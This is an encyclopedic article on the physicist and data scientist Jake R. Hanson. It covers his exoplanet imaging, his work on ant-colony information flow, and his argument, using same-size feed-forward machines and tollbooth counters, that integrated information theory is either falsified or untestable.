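# Jake R. Hanson: career and work on integrated information theory

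## Hanson's training, doctorate and later work

Jake R. Hanson is a physicist and data scientist whose best-developed work is a criticism of integrated information theory (IIT), the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's theory that a physical system is conscious to the degree that its parts act on one another as a whole. Hanson took up IIT as a doctoral student in astrophysics at Arizona State University because he wanted a quantity that could distinguish living from non-living matter. IIT offered Φ (phi), a number that its proponents define for any physical system and interpret as the amount of consciousness in it. In his dissertation, *Falsification of the Integrated Information Theory of Consciousness* (Hanson, 2021), he came to argue that the definition of Φ does not fix a single value, and that the theory is either already false or untestable. The dissertation and his papers with his supervisor,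 Sara Imari Walker, apply the mathematics published by IIT's proponents to systems with only a few parts, so a reader can check most of the argument without taking a position on what consciousness is.

### Education and doctorate

Hanson traces his choice of subject to the summer after high school, when he toured Kitt Peak National Observatory in Arizona and learned about the supermassive black hole at the centre of the galaxy. He told ASU News in a spring 2021 graduate profile, *Astrophysics graduate looks forward to making a positive impact*, that he remembered "feeling awestruck by the magnitude of the forces involved". His undated *Data Science Portfolio* lists three bachelor's degrees, in physics, astronomy and applied mathematics.

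Hanson first did research at Steward Observatory, the University of Arizona's astronomy institute, where he worked under the astronomer Dániel Apai on photographing planets around other stars. The *Exoplanets Group* page of Apai's Exoplanet Research Group shows Hanson in its 2015 photograph and lists him as a former undergraduate researcher who went on to graduate study at Arizona State. *High-Cadence, High-Contrast Imaging for Exoplanet Mapping* (Apai, Kasper and colleagues, 2016), which Hanson co-authored, still gives Steward as his address.

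Hanson joined the School of Earth and Space Exploration at Arizona State, where he held a University Graduate Fellowship and worked under Walker, an associate professor there and deputy director of the university's Beyond Center for Fundamental Concepts in Science. In his dissertation's acknowledgements he thanks Walker for five years of freedom to think, so they began working together in about 2016. He defended in March 2021, and the dissertation is dated May 2021. His doctorate is in astrophysics, though the dissertation is about consciousness and most of its later readers come from neuroscience and philosophy.

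Walker chaired the committee. The other members were Steven Desch, who models how planets form; Christopher Groppi, who builds instruments for radio telescopes; Sang-Heon Shim, who studies minerals under the pressures found inside planets; and Theodore Pavlic, an engineer by training who works on decision-making in ant colonies. The committee was well suited to a thesis on planets, life and collective behaviour, but it had no neuroscientist or philosopher of mind. Hanson thanked the members for supervising a project that "starts in astrophysics and ends in cognitive neuroscience".

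This matters more for some of the dissertation's claims than for others. The dissertation reports no measurements of brains. Its central chapters are about the definition of Φ and about machines with a few on-off components, and a physicist or an engineer can check those as well as anyone. Training matters more for the claims about what counts as a fair test of a theory of consciousness. Specialists reviewed those claims when Hanson and Walker submitted them to journals. The resulting papers were a 2019 paper in *Entropy* on systems that behave alike but differ in Φ, and two in *Neuroscience of Consciousness*, one in 2021 on falsification and one in 2023 on the many values of Φ.

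In the 2021 university profile, Hanson's supervisor, Walker, called him "exceptionally talented as a deep and careful thinker". Hanson credited her with making it fun to do physics with others and with teaching him to enjoy the process of science more than the result, since nobody can guarantee the result they want. He also said he had once thought of science as a body of knowledge detached from the wishes of the people who make it, but graduate school taught him how closely people are tied to their ideas. The profile does not connect this remark to IIT. ASU News described the dissertation as a study of the origin and nature of life and did not mention consciousness, a description that fits the question Hanson began with better than the one he answered.

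Hanson was not planning an academic career. When asked what came next, he named quantitative finance or data science, saying that astrophysics teaches skills other fields value. He intended to earn money to help the people around him.

### Data science and the continuing dispute

On the code-sharing site GitHub, the profile *jakehanson* gives his occupation as "Senior Data Scientist, Marketing and Web Optimization" and notes that his corporate contributions are private. Neither the profile nor the portfolio is dated, but both include a project built on GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in March 2023, so their current versions date from then or later. The portfolio includes both scientific and commercial work. The scientific projects include the planet images, a model of the interior of the dwarf planet Haumea and two studies of ants. The commercial ones include a calculation of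 how many extra sales a discount must bring in to pay for itself, and a method for putting accurate error bars on comparisons between two versions of a web page. Hanson also tested a stock-options strategy on six years of data. He found an average gain of 2.12 per cent per trade for one composite index, but showed that small changes in the choice of index could turn the gain into a loss, and advised against relying on the strategy.

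He kept working on IIT alongside the job. *On the non-uniqueness problem in integrated information theory* (Hanson and Walker, 2023), published that June, lists three affiliations for Hanson: the School of Earth and Space Exploration, the Beyond Center, and the Association for Mathematical Consciousness Science, a society for researchers who study consciousness with formal methods, with an address at the Munich Center for Mathematical Philosophy. On 7 December 2023 he gave a talk with the same title as his dissertation at the Université du Québec à Montréal (UQAM), in the seminar of its doctoral programme in cognitive computing. The speaker's biography in UQAM's *Séminaire au DIC* (2023) describes him as a senior data scientist at an unnamed financial technology company in Salt Lake City. It also credits him with exposing a "pseudoscientific handling of core ideas" in IIT.

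On 15 September 2023, a group of scholars posted an open letter calling IIT pseudoscience. *Prominent Consciousness Theory Is Slammed as Bogus Science*, in Scientific American, counted 124 signatories and reported an uproar in the field. Some of the group later defended the charge at greater length in a *Nature Neuroscience* comment. *What makes a theory of consciousness unscientific?* (Klincewicz, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) argued that the theory's core claims could not be tested even in principle. Hanson is one of the comment's nearly one hundred contributing authors, with the mathematical association as his only affiliation. His name on it is evidence that he shares its position, but does not show which parts he wrote. The comment relies heavily on the impossibility of calculating Φ for a human being, while Hanson's own papers also report problems in systems for which anyone with a computer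 can calculate it.

### Integrated information theory and Φ

Tononi introduced IIT in 2004. Hanson's work addresses version 3.0, which dates from 2014; version 4.0 followed in 2023 with different mathematics. In every version, the theory's proponents start with properties that they take to hold of every experience, which they call axioms. They translate each axiom into a condition on physical systems, then turn the conditions into formulas. Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026) summarise the version 4.0 axioms in *Integrated information theory*: experience exists, exists for itself, is specific, is a single whole, has definite limits, and has internal structure. Proponents reason that if experience is a single whole, the physical system underlying it must also be a whole, meaning that its parts taken separately do not account for what it does. Φ is meant to measure this. According to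 the theory, a system with Φ of zero is not conscious, and a higher Φ means more consciousness.

Calculating Φ requires the system's present state and its transition table, which lists, for each state the system can be in, the next state or the probability of each possible next state. The system's purpose, what it is made of, and how it behaves towards the outside world affect the calculation only as far as they show up in the table.

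Hanson puts the core of the idea into a few lines. Let p(x0) stand for the probabilities of the system's states now, and M for its transition table written as a matrix. One step later the probabilities are p(x1) = M p(x0). Next, cut the system in two, so that neither part receives anything from the other. The matrix for the cut system is a product of two smaller ones, M̂ = M₁ ⊗ M₂, and it yields a different forecast, p̂(x1) = M̂ p(x0). Some measure of distance between probability distributions, D, tells how far the two forecasts lie apart. There are usually many ways to cut a system, and Φ is the distance for the cut that does the least damage:

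Φ = min D[p(x1) || p̂(x1)]

Φ is determined by the cut that makes the least difference, so two brains in separate rooms have Φ = 0 as a pair. Each brain has a lot of activity inside it, but a cut between the rooms changes nothing.

The formula is simplified and does not show one detail that Hanson's argument needs. In version 3.0, a cut severs the signals from one part to another but leaves the return signals intact. Comparing two ways of wiring a pair of switches, A and B, shows why this matters. Each state of the pair is written with A first and B second, using 1 for on and 0 for off.

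| State now (A, B) | Next state if A and B copy each other | Next state if A keeps its state and B copies A |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | 00 | 00 |
| 01 | 10 | 00 |
| 10 | 01 | 11 |
| 11 | 11 | 11 |

Both systems start in state 11, and in both the next state is certain to be 11. In the system where the switches copy each other, the signal from B to A can be cut by replacing it with a coin toss. A is then equally likely to be on or off while B stays on, so the predicted next state is 11 or 01 with equal probability. If D is relative entropy, a standard measure of the information lost when one distribution replaces another, this cut loses one bit. Cutting the signal from A to B also loses one bit, so the smallest loss is one bit and this simple version of Φ equals 1. In the other system, B sends no signal to A, so cutting that direction loses nothing. The smallest loss is therefore zero and Φ = 0,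 even though B depends entirely on A.

The copying pair has feedback, meaning influence runs in a loop between its parts. The other pair is feed-forward, meaning influence between the parts runs only one way. In a system of any size, if influence runs strictly one way, some one-way cut severs nothing, so Φ is zero. IIT therefore requires feedback for consciousness. The full calculation in version 3.0 is much longer than this example because it uses a different distance measure and repeats the comparison for every subset of the parts. Researchers normally use a program called PyPhi to do it. Version 4.0 adds a separate quantity, φₛ, to decide which collection of parts is conscious, and keeps Φ as the measure of how much consciousness there is.

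It is hard to find out whether any of this is true of brains. Barrett and colleagues, who admire the theory's ambition, point out that nobody has computed Φ for a real physical system. The published calculations are for models made of on-off units that update in steps and whose next state depends only on the present one. Brain activity, as researchers normally describe it, also depends on earlier states, and the formulas have no definite output for such a system. Experimenters instead use stand-ins for Φ, the most successful of which is an index of how varied the brain's electrical response to a magnetic pulse is. The index drops in deep sleep and under anaesthesia, which is consistent with both IIT and rival theories. Barrett and colleagues insist that it is a proxy for Φ, not an approximation to it.

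A test of the theory compares a prediction with an inference, and the two must be able to disagree. The theory derives the prediction from the system's internal wiring and present state. The experimenter draws the inference from independent evidence, usually what the subject says or does. If a theory predicts from a brain scan that a person is seeing a cat, and the person reports a dog, either the prediction or the inference must be wrong. Hanson uses "falsification" to mean showing a theory false through a mismatch of this kind. In his example, IIT would be false if a conscious human turned out to have Φ = 0.

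No one can find such a human while Φ for a human has no value. But a mismatch can also arise from holding behaviour fixed and changing the wiring. An experimenter who judges by behaviour must draw the same conclusion about two machines that do exactly the same things, but IIT has to treat them differently if one has feedback and the other has none. In *Integrated Information Theory and Isomorphic Feed-Forward Philosophical Zombies* (2019), Hanson and Walker built such a pair, with the same number of parts in each machine.

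## How the search for life led Hanson to a theory of consciousness

Hanson's early research was on the brightness of distant planets, and his dissertation is about a formula for consciousness. In its first chapter, he connects the two by arguing that astronomers cannot interpret a gas in a planet's atmosphere without some idea of how likely life is. In his view, estimating that likelihood requires a definition of life, and a measure of consciousness might supply one.

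### Measuring the planets of HR 8799

Astronomers had already discovered four planets around the star HR 8799 by direct imaging. In December 2014 Apai's team photographed them on five successive nights with SPHERE, a planet-imaging instrument on the Very Large Telescope in Chile. The team wanted to know how precisely they could compare the planets' brightnesses. A planet with patchy clouds brightens and dims as it turns, so a series of sufficiently precise measurements would give the length of its day and, eventually, a map of its clouds.

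The main obstacle is starlight. Even with a mask over the star, small defects in the optics scatter its light into speckles about as bright as a planet. In his portfolio, Hanson explains a method for removing them called Karhunen–Loève image processing. Software finds the patterns that recur across a set of reference images and subtracts them from the image of interest. The planet remains because it is not part of those patterns.

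For HR 8799, the reference images were other exposures of the same star. During each night's observations, the sky rotated about eight degrees relative to the camera while the speckles stayed in place, so the planets shifted slightly between exposures. The team avoided references in which a planet had barely moved, because subtracting those would have removed the planet along with the speckles. Apai and colleagues credit their version of the method to an earlier conference abstract by Hanson and Apai, from 2015.

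To measure a planet's brightness, the team added an artificial planet of negative brightness to the raw exposures and adjusted it until it cancelled the real one. They also varied the artificial planet from exposure to exposure according to image quality, which they judged from four spots of light that the instrument produces around the star. Poor conditions ruined the fourth night. Over the other four, the typical error was about 0.1 magnitudes, or 10 per cent in brightness, compared with about 0.3 magnitudes for a standard method. This estimate assumes that the planets' brightness stayed constant, so it counts all night-to-night variation as error.

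The team therefore produced a better method but did not measure any planet's rotation. Ten per cent would be enough for a planet that varied as much as the most variable brown dwarf then known (an object between a planet and a star in mass), which varied by about 27 per cent. Most brown dwarfs vary much less. In his portfolio, Hanson writes of detecting "new exoplanets", which the technique can do, but the paper did not report any.

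### From a gas in an atmosphere to a definition of life

Pictures like these show that a planet exists. To find evidence of life, astronomers would search its spectrum for gases that living things produce, and Hanson considers oxygen the most promising of these for the near future. Lifeless chemistry can make oxygen too. Oxygen together with methane is stronger evidence of life than oxygen alone, because the two gases destroy each other and something must keep replacing them. Oxygen without carbon monoxide is also a better sign, since sunlight acting on the atmosphere would tend to produce both, but neither finding would rule out a lifeless source.

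Past claims of possible alien life give some reason for caution. Hanson recalls the supposed traces of life in a Martian meteorite, the irregular dimming of Tabby's Star (which some astronomers thought might be due to alien structures), and the report of phosphine on Venus. In each case, researchers suggested life because they could find no adequate non-biological explanation. Later work favoured ordinary chemistry for the meteorite and dust for the star, and Hanson attributes the phosphine report to a data-processing error.

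He proposes to handle such cases with Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence:

P(life | data) = P(data | life) P(life) / [P(data | life) P(life) + P(data | no life) P(no life)]

The left side is the probability that a planet has life, given the observation. P(data | life) is the probability of that observation if the planet has life, and P(data | no life) is its probability if the planet doesn't. P(life) is the prior, the probability assigned to life before the observation.

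Suppose that every inhabited planet shows oxygen, and that one lifeless planet in a thousand does too. Hanson mentions two possible priors, one for a universe where life is fairly common and one for a universe where it is extremely rare:

| Prior probability of life | Calculation | Probability of life after finding oxygen |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.0001 / (0.0001 + 0.001 × 0.9999) | about 9 per cent |
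| 1 in 10²⁴ | 10⁻²⁴ / (10⁻²⁴ + about 0.001) | about 1 in 10²¹ |

The observation multiplies the odds of life by a thousand in both rows, which makes life a serious possibility in the first row but makes almost no practical difference in the second.

Hanson thinks some evidence would prove that a planet has life, whatever the prior. Seasonal changes in a planet's colour, like those of vegetation on Earth, have no known lifeless cause, so he sets P(data | no life) to zero, and the formula then makes life certain. But the probability isn't zero, because an unknown cause is still possible, and if life is as rare as one in 10²⁴, even a minute chance of such a cause outweighs the chance of life. Phosphine on Venus had no known lifeless source either. The correction helps Hanson's larger argument, because it means the prior matters even for the best evidence.

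Nobody knows the prior probability of life, because Earth is the only planet known to be inhabited. Hanson argues that this probability will stay unconstrained as long as nobody can define life. He finds NASA's definition, "a self-sustaining chemical system capable of Darwinian evolution", unhelpful because it leaves out how life begins, is based on life on Earth, and provides no number to put into the formula.

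Hanson's step from a prior to a definition is weaker than he makes it look. Astronomers can use a definition of life to decide what to count, but not to predict how much of it they will find. Chemists have an exact definition of water, but they can't work out from it what fraction of planets have oceans. Estimating P(life) would require a theory of how often the chemistry of a young planet produces living things. Hanson partly allows for this by asking that a definition include a mechanism, as "water is H₂O" helps to explain why water boils at the temperature it does. But he goes on to look for a score for a system that already exists. Even a perfect score of that kind would leave the prior unknown, though it might help researchers decide whether something they had found was alive.

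Hanson takes the mechanism from his supervisor, Walker, who suggests treating life as a process in which information shapes matter. Walker compares this with gravity, which acts everywhere, though physicists learn most about it from massive bodies. The effects of information may likewise be strongest in living things. On this view, a screwdriver found on Mars would be evidence of life even though it has no metabolism, because only a living process could account for it. In the passage Hanson quotes, Walker concedes that physicists do not yet know precisely what "information" means here.

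Hanson turns the proposal into a testable ranking. Oil droplets can move together in ways that resemble animal behaviour, but he expects them to process less information than an ant colony, and an ant colony to process less than a human brain. A measure that put all three in that order might also distinguish living from non-living matter in less familiar cases.

### Ant colonies and the attempt to measure information

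Hanson knew the middle case first-hand. Stephen Pratt, a biologist at Arizona State, studies *Temnothorax rugatulus*, a small ant that lives in crevices in colonies of about 200. When a colony moves, its members must settle on one new crevice, although no ant compares all the candidates. Pratt's laboratory had marked each ant with a unique colour code and recorded colonies as they moved, but the data "sat around for a long time", he said in ASU News' *From ants to algorithms* (2020). He credited engineers such as Gabriele Valentini and Theodore Pavlic, and physicists such as Walker, with a new way of looking at the data. Valentini, a computer scientist by background, led the statistical analysis.

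The resulting paper, which Hanson co-authored, appeared in *Proceedings of the Royal Society B* in April 2020. The team grouped ants by their behaviour, traced which ants recruited which, and found four roles. Primary ants, about a third of the colony, search for sites and lead one another to them in "tandem runs" of one leader and one follower. Secondary ants, about a fifth, are carried to the new site by a primary ant and later carry others there. Passive ants, about 40 per cent, wait to be carried. The remaining tenth or so visit the new site several times without seeming to help choose it or move the colony. The team called them wanderers and did not know what they were doing, though they might be looking for food or a better nest.

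The move speeds up once enough ants have gathered at a site, a threshold that biologists call a quorum. In *Quorum sensing without counting, a discounting approach*, a talk that lists Hanson as a collaborator, Pavlic (2018) proposed a way for an ant to detect a quorum that is simpler than counting the nestmates it meets. An ant wandering through a nest keeps coming back to the entrance, and the more crowded the nest is, the more recently the ant will probably have bumped into another. It therefore needs only a fading trace of its latest encounter. In simulations, the rule produced choices and response times broadly similar to those of real ants.

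The group developed the idea in *Quorum sensing without deliberation* (2021), published in *Swarm Intelligence*. On his site, Hanson describes the model as ants moving like particles in Brownian motion, the random jostling of specks in a fluid. The team could adjust the random walk to fit a nest's shape and the density of ants that makes a quorum there. Part of the decision would then depend on the nest's geometry instead of on processing in the ant's brain. The model shows that a very simple mechanism could let ants sense a quorum, but not that they use it, since a different rule might produce the same behaviour.

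That gap between behaviour and mechanism is the subject of a paper that Hanson wrote with Walker, Valentini and Hyunju Kim, whose own research included the networks of proteins that control cells. Kim, Valentini and colleagues (2021), in *Informational architecture across non-living and living collectives*, suggest that there is no sharp line between living and non-living things, only a spectrum, and that the way a system stores and passes on information may determine its place. Their main tool is transfer entropy, which measures how much better one can predict the next state of X by knowing the present state of Y as well as X's own past:

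T(Y→X) = Σ p(xₙ₊₁, xₙ⁽ᵏ⁾, yₙ) log [p(xₙ₊₁ | xₙ⁽ᵏ⁾, yₙ) / p(xₙ₊₁ | xₙ⁽ᵏ⁾)]

Here xₙ⁽ᵏ⁾ stands for the last k states of X, and the full definition lets k grow without limit. If X's next state is a fair coin toss given its own past, but can be predicted exactly from Y's present state, the transfer entropy is one bit. Unlike Φ, transfer entropy can be above zero when influence runs in only one direction. It measures prediction, which is not always the same as cause.

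The measure of information flow gave an unexpected result for tandem runs, in which two insects walk in single file. In termites, the leader controlled both when the pair moved and which way it turned. In *Temnothorax* ants, the leader controlled the turns, but the follower controlled the stopping and starting. The leading ant is showing its follower the way to a nest, while the termites are a newly formed couple trying to stay together as they search.

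A second example comes from Kim's earlier work with Walker and others, which modeled the nine proteins that control cell division in fission yeast. Each protein is either present or absent, which gives 512 possible states. The yeast network transferred more information in total, and spread the transfer more evenly, than most random networks of the same size, whether or not they also matched its pattern of links. Holding four of the proteins at fixed values was enough to steer the whole network to its normal state from any starting point. Most of the information transfer that distinguished yeast from the random networks was between those four proteins and the other five.

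None of this tests Hanson's ranking, because the ants and termites are both alive and the random networks are scrambled versions of a model, not samples of non-living matter. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that nobody had yet systematically compared living and non-living systems. They also warn that computer simulations may be a poor substitute, because the programmer chooses the rules and the measures are sensitive to that choice. The warning applies to simulated ants as much as to simulated droplets. In a news item, the Santa Fe Institute, a centre for research on complex systems, presented the paper as preparation for recognising life on other planets (Santa Fe Institute's *Research brief* (2021)). That is a fair account of the paper's aim, but its results fall well short of it.

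### From life to consciousness

Kim and colleagues recommend using many measures side by side and include integrated information among the promising ones. In his dissertation, Hanson names five candidates and picks integrated information. Its measure, Φ, already had a definition and a claimed link to consciousness, which people already recognise. Integrated information theory (IIT) was also prominent. By Hanson's count of Scopus citations, it had recently overtaken its main rival, global neuronal workspace theory.

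If each ant in a colony of 200 is simply on or off, the colony has 2²⁰⁰ possible states, or more than 10⁶⁰, which is far too many to write out the transition table that Φ requires. The plan could have worked only for small models or with some substitute for Φ. A more serious problem is explaining why a measure of consciousness should be relevant to life, and Hanson gives two reasons.

One assumption is that whatever is conscious must be alive. Hanson calls this a "trivial step" because it is hard to imagine consciousness without life. But all the uncontroversial examples of consciousness are animals, so the difficulty may reflect a lack of other examples. The assumption also fits badly with IIT. Later in the dissertation, Hanson describes an electronic coin counter with three on-off components and a Φ above zero. If any system with a Φ above zero is conscious, and everything conscious is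 alive, then the coin counter is alive. A supporter of IIT could accept that the counter is conscious and deny that consciousness requires life. Someone who thinks life comes in degrees could call the counter very slightly alive, but then a Φ above zero would no longer separate living from non-living things, which was the reason for wanting it.

Even if everything conscious is alive, a test for consciousness would identify only some living things and leave the rest undecided. Hanson himself says that most of the search for life on distant planets concerns unintelligent organisms that make oxygen. If microbes like these are not conscious, even a perfect test would miss them.

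His other reason is a stronger claim, which avoids this objection. Under the "strong life-mind continuity thesis", minds are an enriched form of the organisation already present in all living things. Hanson infers that if the thesis holds, a measure of consciousness *is* a measure of life. But in the weaker version he quotes, from the philosopher Andy Clark, the same basic concepts, such as self-organisation and circular causation, would turn out to be central to understanding both life and mind. Even if the same concepts explain both, a measure of one may not be a measure of the other. The motion of molecules explains both the temperature and the pressure of a gas, for example, but a thermometer doesn't measure pressure. To get from Clark's thesis to Hanson's conclusion, one would need a further argument that Φ measures exactly what life and mind have in common.

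By the end of the dissertation, Hanson had largely given up the substitution. In the last chapter, he treats life and consciousness as different scientific questions, because consciousness is subjective while life can be observed from outside like any other natural phenomenon. He also argues that if researchers define life as complexity, no observation can count against the definition, and if they check their complexity scores against their existing sense of what is alive, they can at best recover what they already believed. This objection applies to his original ranking, since finding droplets, ants and brains in the expected order would only have matched existing beliefs.

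Hanson now wanted a definition of life to explain why living things have the properties they do, and to make predictions that researchers can check without first assuming the definition. He had planned to examine the foundations of Φ and then apply it to living and non-living systems, but the examination took up the rest of the dissertation, and he did not return to the droplets and the ants.

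## The argument from machines that behave alike but differ in Φ

Hanson's first published result on Φ concerned feedback. Earlier in 2019, Adrien Doerig and colleagues had made the "unfolding argument" that a feed-forward system can reproduce the behaviour of any system with feedback, though it usually needs many more parts. But under IIT, the feed-forward copy has Φ = 0 whatever the original's Φ.

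In *Integrated Information Theory and Isomorphic Feed-Forward Philosophical Zombies*, Hanson and Walker constructed feed-forward copies of certain machines. Each copy has exactly as many parts as the original and passes through the same sequence of states under new labels. For these machines, the result answers a possible objection from defenders of IIT, that a larger feed-forward copy is not equivalent to the original because it is less efficient. IIT's proponents had linked feedback to efficiency, since it often lets a small network do the work of a large one, and had suggested that evolution might favour high Φ for that reason. The "zombies" in the title are philosophers' term for beings that behave like conscious ones but have no experience.

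### A copy of the same size

Their smallest example has two switches. In the original, the first switch turns on only if both are on (an AND gate), and the second turns on if at least one is on (an OR gate). In the copy, the first switch keeps its own state and the second is still an OR gate.

| State now | Next state in the original | Next state in the copy |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | 00 | 00 |
| 01 | 01 | 01 |
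| 10 | 01 | 11 |
| 11 | 11 | 11 |

Each machine has three states that do not change and a fourth that changes to one of them. Swapping the labels 01 and 11 throughout the original's list of transitions gives the copy's list. But in the original the two switches influence each other, and Hanson and Walker report a Φ above zero for all its states. In the copy the second switch does not influence the first, so Φ = 0.

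To find such a relabelling, they sort the machine's states into two equal blocks so that all the states in a block move to the same block at the next step. They then split each block in half under the same rule, and continue until every block holds one state. The first bit of the new label records which of the two original blocks a state is in, the second records which half of that block, and so on. Because the finer divisions never affect where a block goes next, each bit can be updated from its own value and the bits before it.

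Many machines have no such blocks. Hanson and Walker note that the transitions must be highly symmetrical, and that some eight-state machines cannot run on three bits without feedback. They rely for the general case on the Krohn–Rhodes theorem of 1965, under which a one-way chain of simple components can imitate any machine with a finite number of states. They conclude that every system with a measurable Φ above zero has a counterpart with Φ = 0.

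The theorem does not quite guarantee that, because its components need not be single bits. For example, a barrier that lifts after every third coin needs a cycle of three steps, which a one-way chain of bits cannot produce. A bit that depends only on itself repeats every one or two steps, and each bit added to the chain can at most double the cycle, so the chain can repeat every two, four or eight steps but never every three. The theorem avoids this problem by allowing a component with three states, but building that component out of bits requires feedback. The gap makes the result less general but does not undo it, because a larger feed-forward machine can still count any fixed number of coins, and the argument against IIT needs only one pair of machines.

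### Two ways to run a tollbooth

In *Formalizing falsification for theories of consciousness across computational hierarchies* (2021), Hanson and Walker describe two machines that anyone could build from tabletop electronics. Each controls a tollbooth that lifts its barrier after receiving eight quarters and then resets. The controller needs eight memory states to count the coins, and three bits have exactly eight combinations. Hanson and Walker made the two machines by labelling those states once at random and once by the method of nested blocks. Both machines use 000 as the signal to lift the barrier.

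| Coins received since the last lift | Random labels | Hierarchical labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 000 | 000 |
| 1 | 110 | 100 |
| 2 | 010 | 010 |
| 3 | 101 | 110 |
| 4 | 111 | 001 |
| 5 | 011 | 101 |
| 6 | 001 | 011 |
| 7 | 100 | 111 |
| 8 | back to 000 | back to 000 |

The random labels make the bits depend on one another. State 010 moves to 101, while 011 moves to 001. These starting states differ only in the third bit, but they lead to different values of the first bit, so the first bit depends on the third. The third bit also depends on the first, since 010 moves to 101 but 110 moves to 010. Feedback alone does not guarantee that Φ is above zero, so Hanson and Walker analyzed the circuit with PyPhi and found that Φ was above zero in all eight states.

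For the other machine, the first division is between even and odd counts, which alternate with every coin. The second division pairs each count with the one four coins away: 0 with 4, 1 with 5, 2 with 6, and 3 with 7. Each pair moves as a unit to the next. If Q1, Q2 and Q3 are the three bits now, their next values are:

Q1 → NOT Q1

Q2 → Q2 XOR Q1

Q3 → Q3 XOR (Q1 AND Q2)

XOR gives 1 when its two inputs differ. In words, the first bit flips at every coin, the second flips when the first is 1, and the third flips when the first two are both 1. This is ordinary binary counting with the smallest digit written first. No bit receives anything from a bit to its right, and Φ is zero in every state. (A reader who checks Hanson and Walker's 2020 preprint will also find a table in which the third bit simply copies the second. It is identical to a table for a different machine in the 2019 paper and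 would send 010 to 111, so it is evidently a slip. The circuit itself follows the rules above.)

The first bit takes its input from itself, which looks like a small loop. Hanson and Walker still call the machine feed-forward, because they define the term as each bit depending only on itself and on earlier bits. They need this allowance because the machine has to hold the count between coins, and a one-way chain in which no bit kept its own value would soon settle into one state. The allowance also fits their use of Φ, since the cuts run between parts and a bit's link to itself lies inside a single part. If a version of IIT counted that link as integration, the hierarchical tollbooth might be slightly conscious, and the argument would then need the two tollbooths to differ in how conscious they are.

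### Falsified or untestable

Hanson and Walker describe the tollbooth at three levels. The top level is the abstract machine, a ring of eight states with no labels. The middle level is the labelled machine, in which each state is a particular string of bits. The bottom level is the circuit, built from particular logic gates. Φ depends on the labelled machine, so replacing every AND, OR and NOT gate with an equivalent arrangement of NAND gates does not change Φ.

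They combine these levels with a framework from Kleiner and Hoel's *Falsification and consciousness* (2021), which formalises the comparison between predicted and inferred experience. If replacing one system with another changes the prediction but not the inference, at least one of the two predictions must be wrong, and no experiment is needed to know this. Kleiner and Hoel show that a theory is automatically falsified if its predictions are independent of the inferences, and unfalsifiable if its predictions are strictly dependent on them.

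The two tollbooths behave the same but differ in Φ, so if experience is inferred from behaviour, IIT must be wrong about one of them. To avoid this, a defender of IIT has to infer experience from something inside the machines. But the machines match in size and in their sequence of states, and differ only in the labels and the wiring that goes with them. Since Φ is calculated from those same features, using them to infer experience cannot provide an independent test of IIT's prediction. Hanson and Walker conclude that IIT is falsified if experience is inferred at the level of the abstract machine, and unfalsifiable if it is inferred at the level of the labelled one.

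The choice is awkward for IIT's proponents. In experiments, they test the theory against sleep, anaesthesia and what people report, all of which are behaviour. But when critics present two systems that behave identically, they answer that behaviour does not settle whether the systems differ in consciousness.

The conclusion is harsher than the one Hanson and Walker published in 2019. An early version of that paper said that once someone accepts Φ, "no experimental result can disprove the theory", but they cut the sentence before publication. The published paper ends by leaving other researchers to decide whether consciousness is caused by a machine's wiring or by the computation it performs.

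### Replies on behalf of IIT

IIT's central reply is that the theory never defined consciousness by function. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Integrated Information Theory of Consciousness* explains that the theory requires parts with physical power over one another, which together make a difference to the system itself and not only to outside observers. Two machines can do the same job but differ in how their parts affect one another, just as two clocks can keep the same time with different mechanisms.

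This reply is stronger than Hanson and Walker's talk of "labels" suggests. Each string of bits is a pattern of voltages, and different patterns need different wires, so no one can change the labels without changing the machine. The tollbooths behave alike only while nobody interferes with them. If a technician flips the third bit by hand, the count always shifts by four coins in the hierarchical machine, but by three, four or six in the other, depending on the state.

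Hanson and Walker can grant all this and still ask how the difference in wiring is evidence of a difference in experience. The technician's test confirms that one machine has feedback, which nobody doubted, but it does not show that feedback produces consciousness. Hanson and Walker make a similar point about the claim that an integrated system determines its own future from within. In both machines, the present state fully determines the next one. A component that stores one bit cannot also record whether that bit came from a loop, so they see no reason to call one machine more autonomous than the other. A defender can say that autonomy depends on the pattern of causes and not on any record of it, but this restates IIT's assumption without testing it.

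One could also reject the inference from behaviour. Hanson and Walker concede that nobody can infer consciousness without some prior theory of it, and that a scientist can always blame the inference instead of the prediction without contradiction. They trust sleep and speech as evidence about consciousness because people know from their own case what it is like to be asleep, awake and talking. Nobody knows this about tollbooths. One could therefore accept what people report but infer nothing from a barrier going up, and then the tollbooths would contradict no inference.

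Answering this objection with the unfolding argument requires comparing a human being with a feed-forward system that gives all the same reports. Nobody has built such a system, and the same-size method may not work for anything so complicated. Even if one existed, a defender of IIT could say that we trust human reports partly because they come from brains like our own. The tollbooths make the dilemma's logic easy to check, but they support its first half only weakly, because hardly anyone has a settled way of judging a coin counter's experience.

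The philosopher Niccolò Negro offers a different defence, which Hanson and Walker discuss. He argues that IIT's conclusions about feedback are grounded in its axioms and are not circular, and that the theory can be scientific without being directly falsifiable, provided that it connects with other ideas in ways that let observations bear on the axioms. Hanson and Walker accept that a theory may be scientific without being falsifiable. They object that IIT's proponents protect its principles from all risk of refutation, and that Φ makes no difference to anything observable beyond the internal coding. This objection goes too far if it covers the whole research programme, since laboratory work inspired by IIT has produced results that could have come out differently. It is fairer when applied to the specific claim that feedback is necessary for experience.

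### The same test applied to functionalism

If a measure of consciousness should not depend on wiring, an obvious alternative is to base it on the abstract machine. The 2019 and 2021 papers both point toward this option, and the second suggests group complexity, a measure from mathematics that depends on the pattern of transitions regardless of labels, so both tollbooths would receive the same score. The measure could also be refuted. If it rose when a model of the brain fell asleep, it would conflict with the usual view that sleepers are less conscious. Hanson and Walker doubt that so simple a number could capture what an experience is like, but they consider the measure sound as a scientific proposal.

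In the fifth chapter of his dissertation, Hanson argues against theories of this kind, specifically machine-state functionalism, the view that a mind is a pattern of machine states, whatever the machine is made of. The philosopher Hilary Putnam helped found this view and later attacked it, arguing in 1988 that many different patterns of states can produce the same behaviour. Hanson distinguishes three types of machine-state functionalism and offers a counterexample to each.

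| Type | What the theory's prediction depends on | Hanson's counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The machine's possible states, inputs and transitions | A machine counts to four on one input and to eight on another. Its behaviour changes but its description stays the same. |
| 2 | The same description, plus the inputs received and the states passed through | Someone disconnects the machine from its motors. Its behaviour stops but its internal states carry on. |
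| 3 | The same description, plus the way sensors and motors connect to it | The machine receives different physical inputs. Its behaviour changes but its connections stay the same. |

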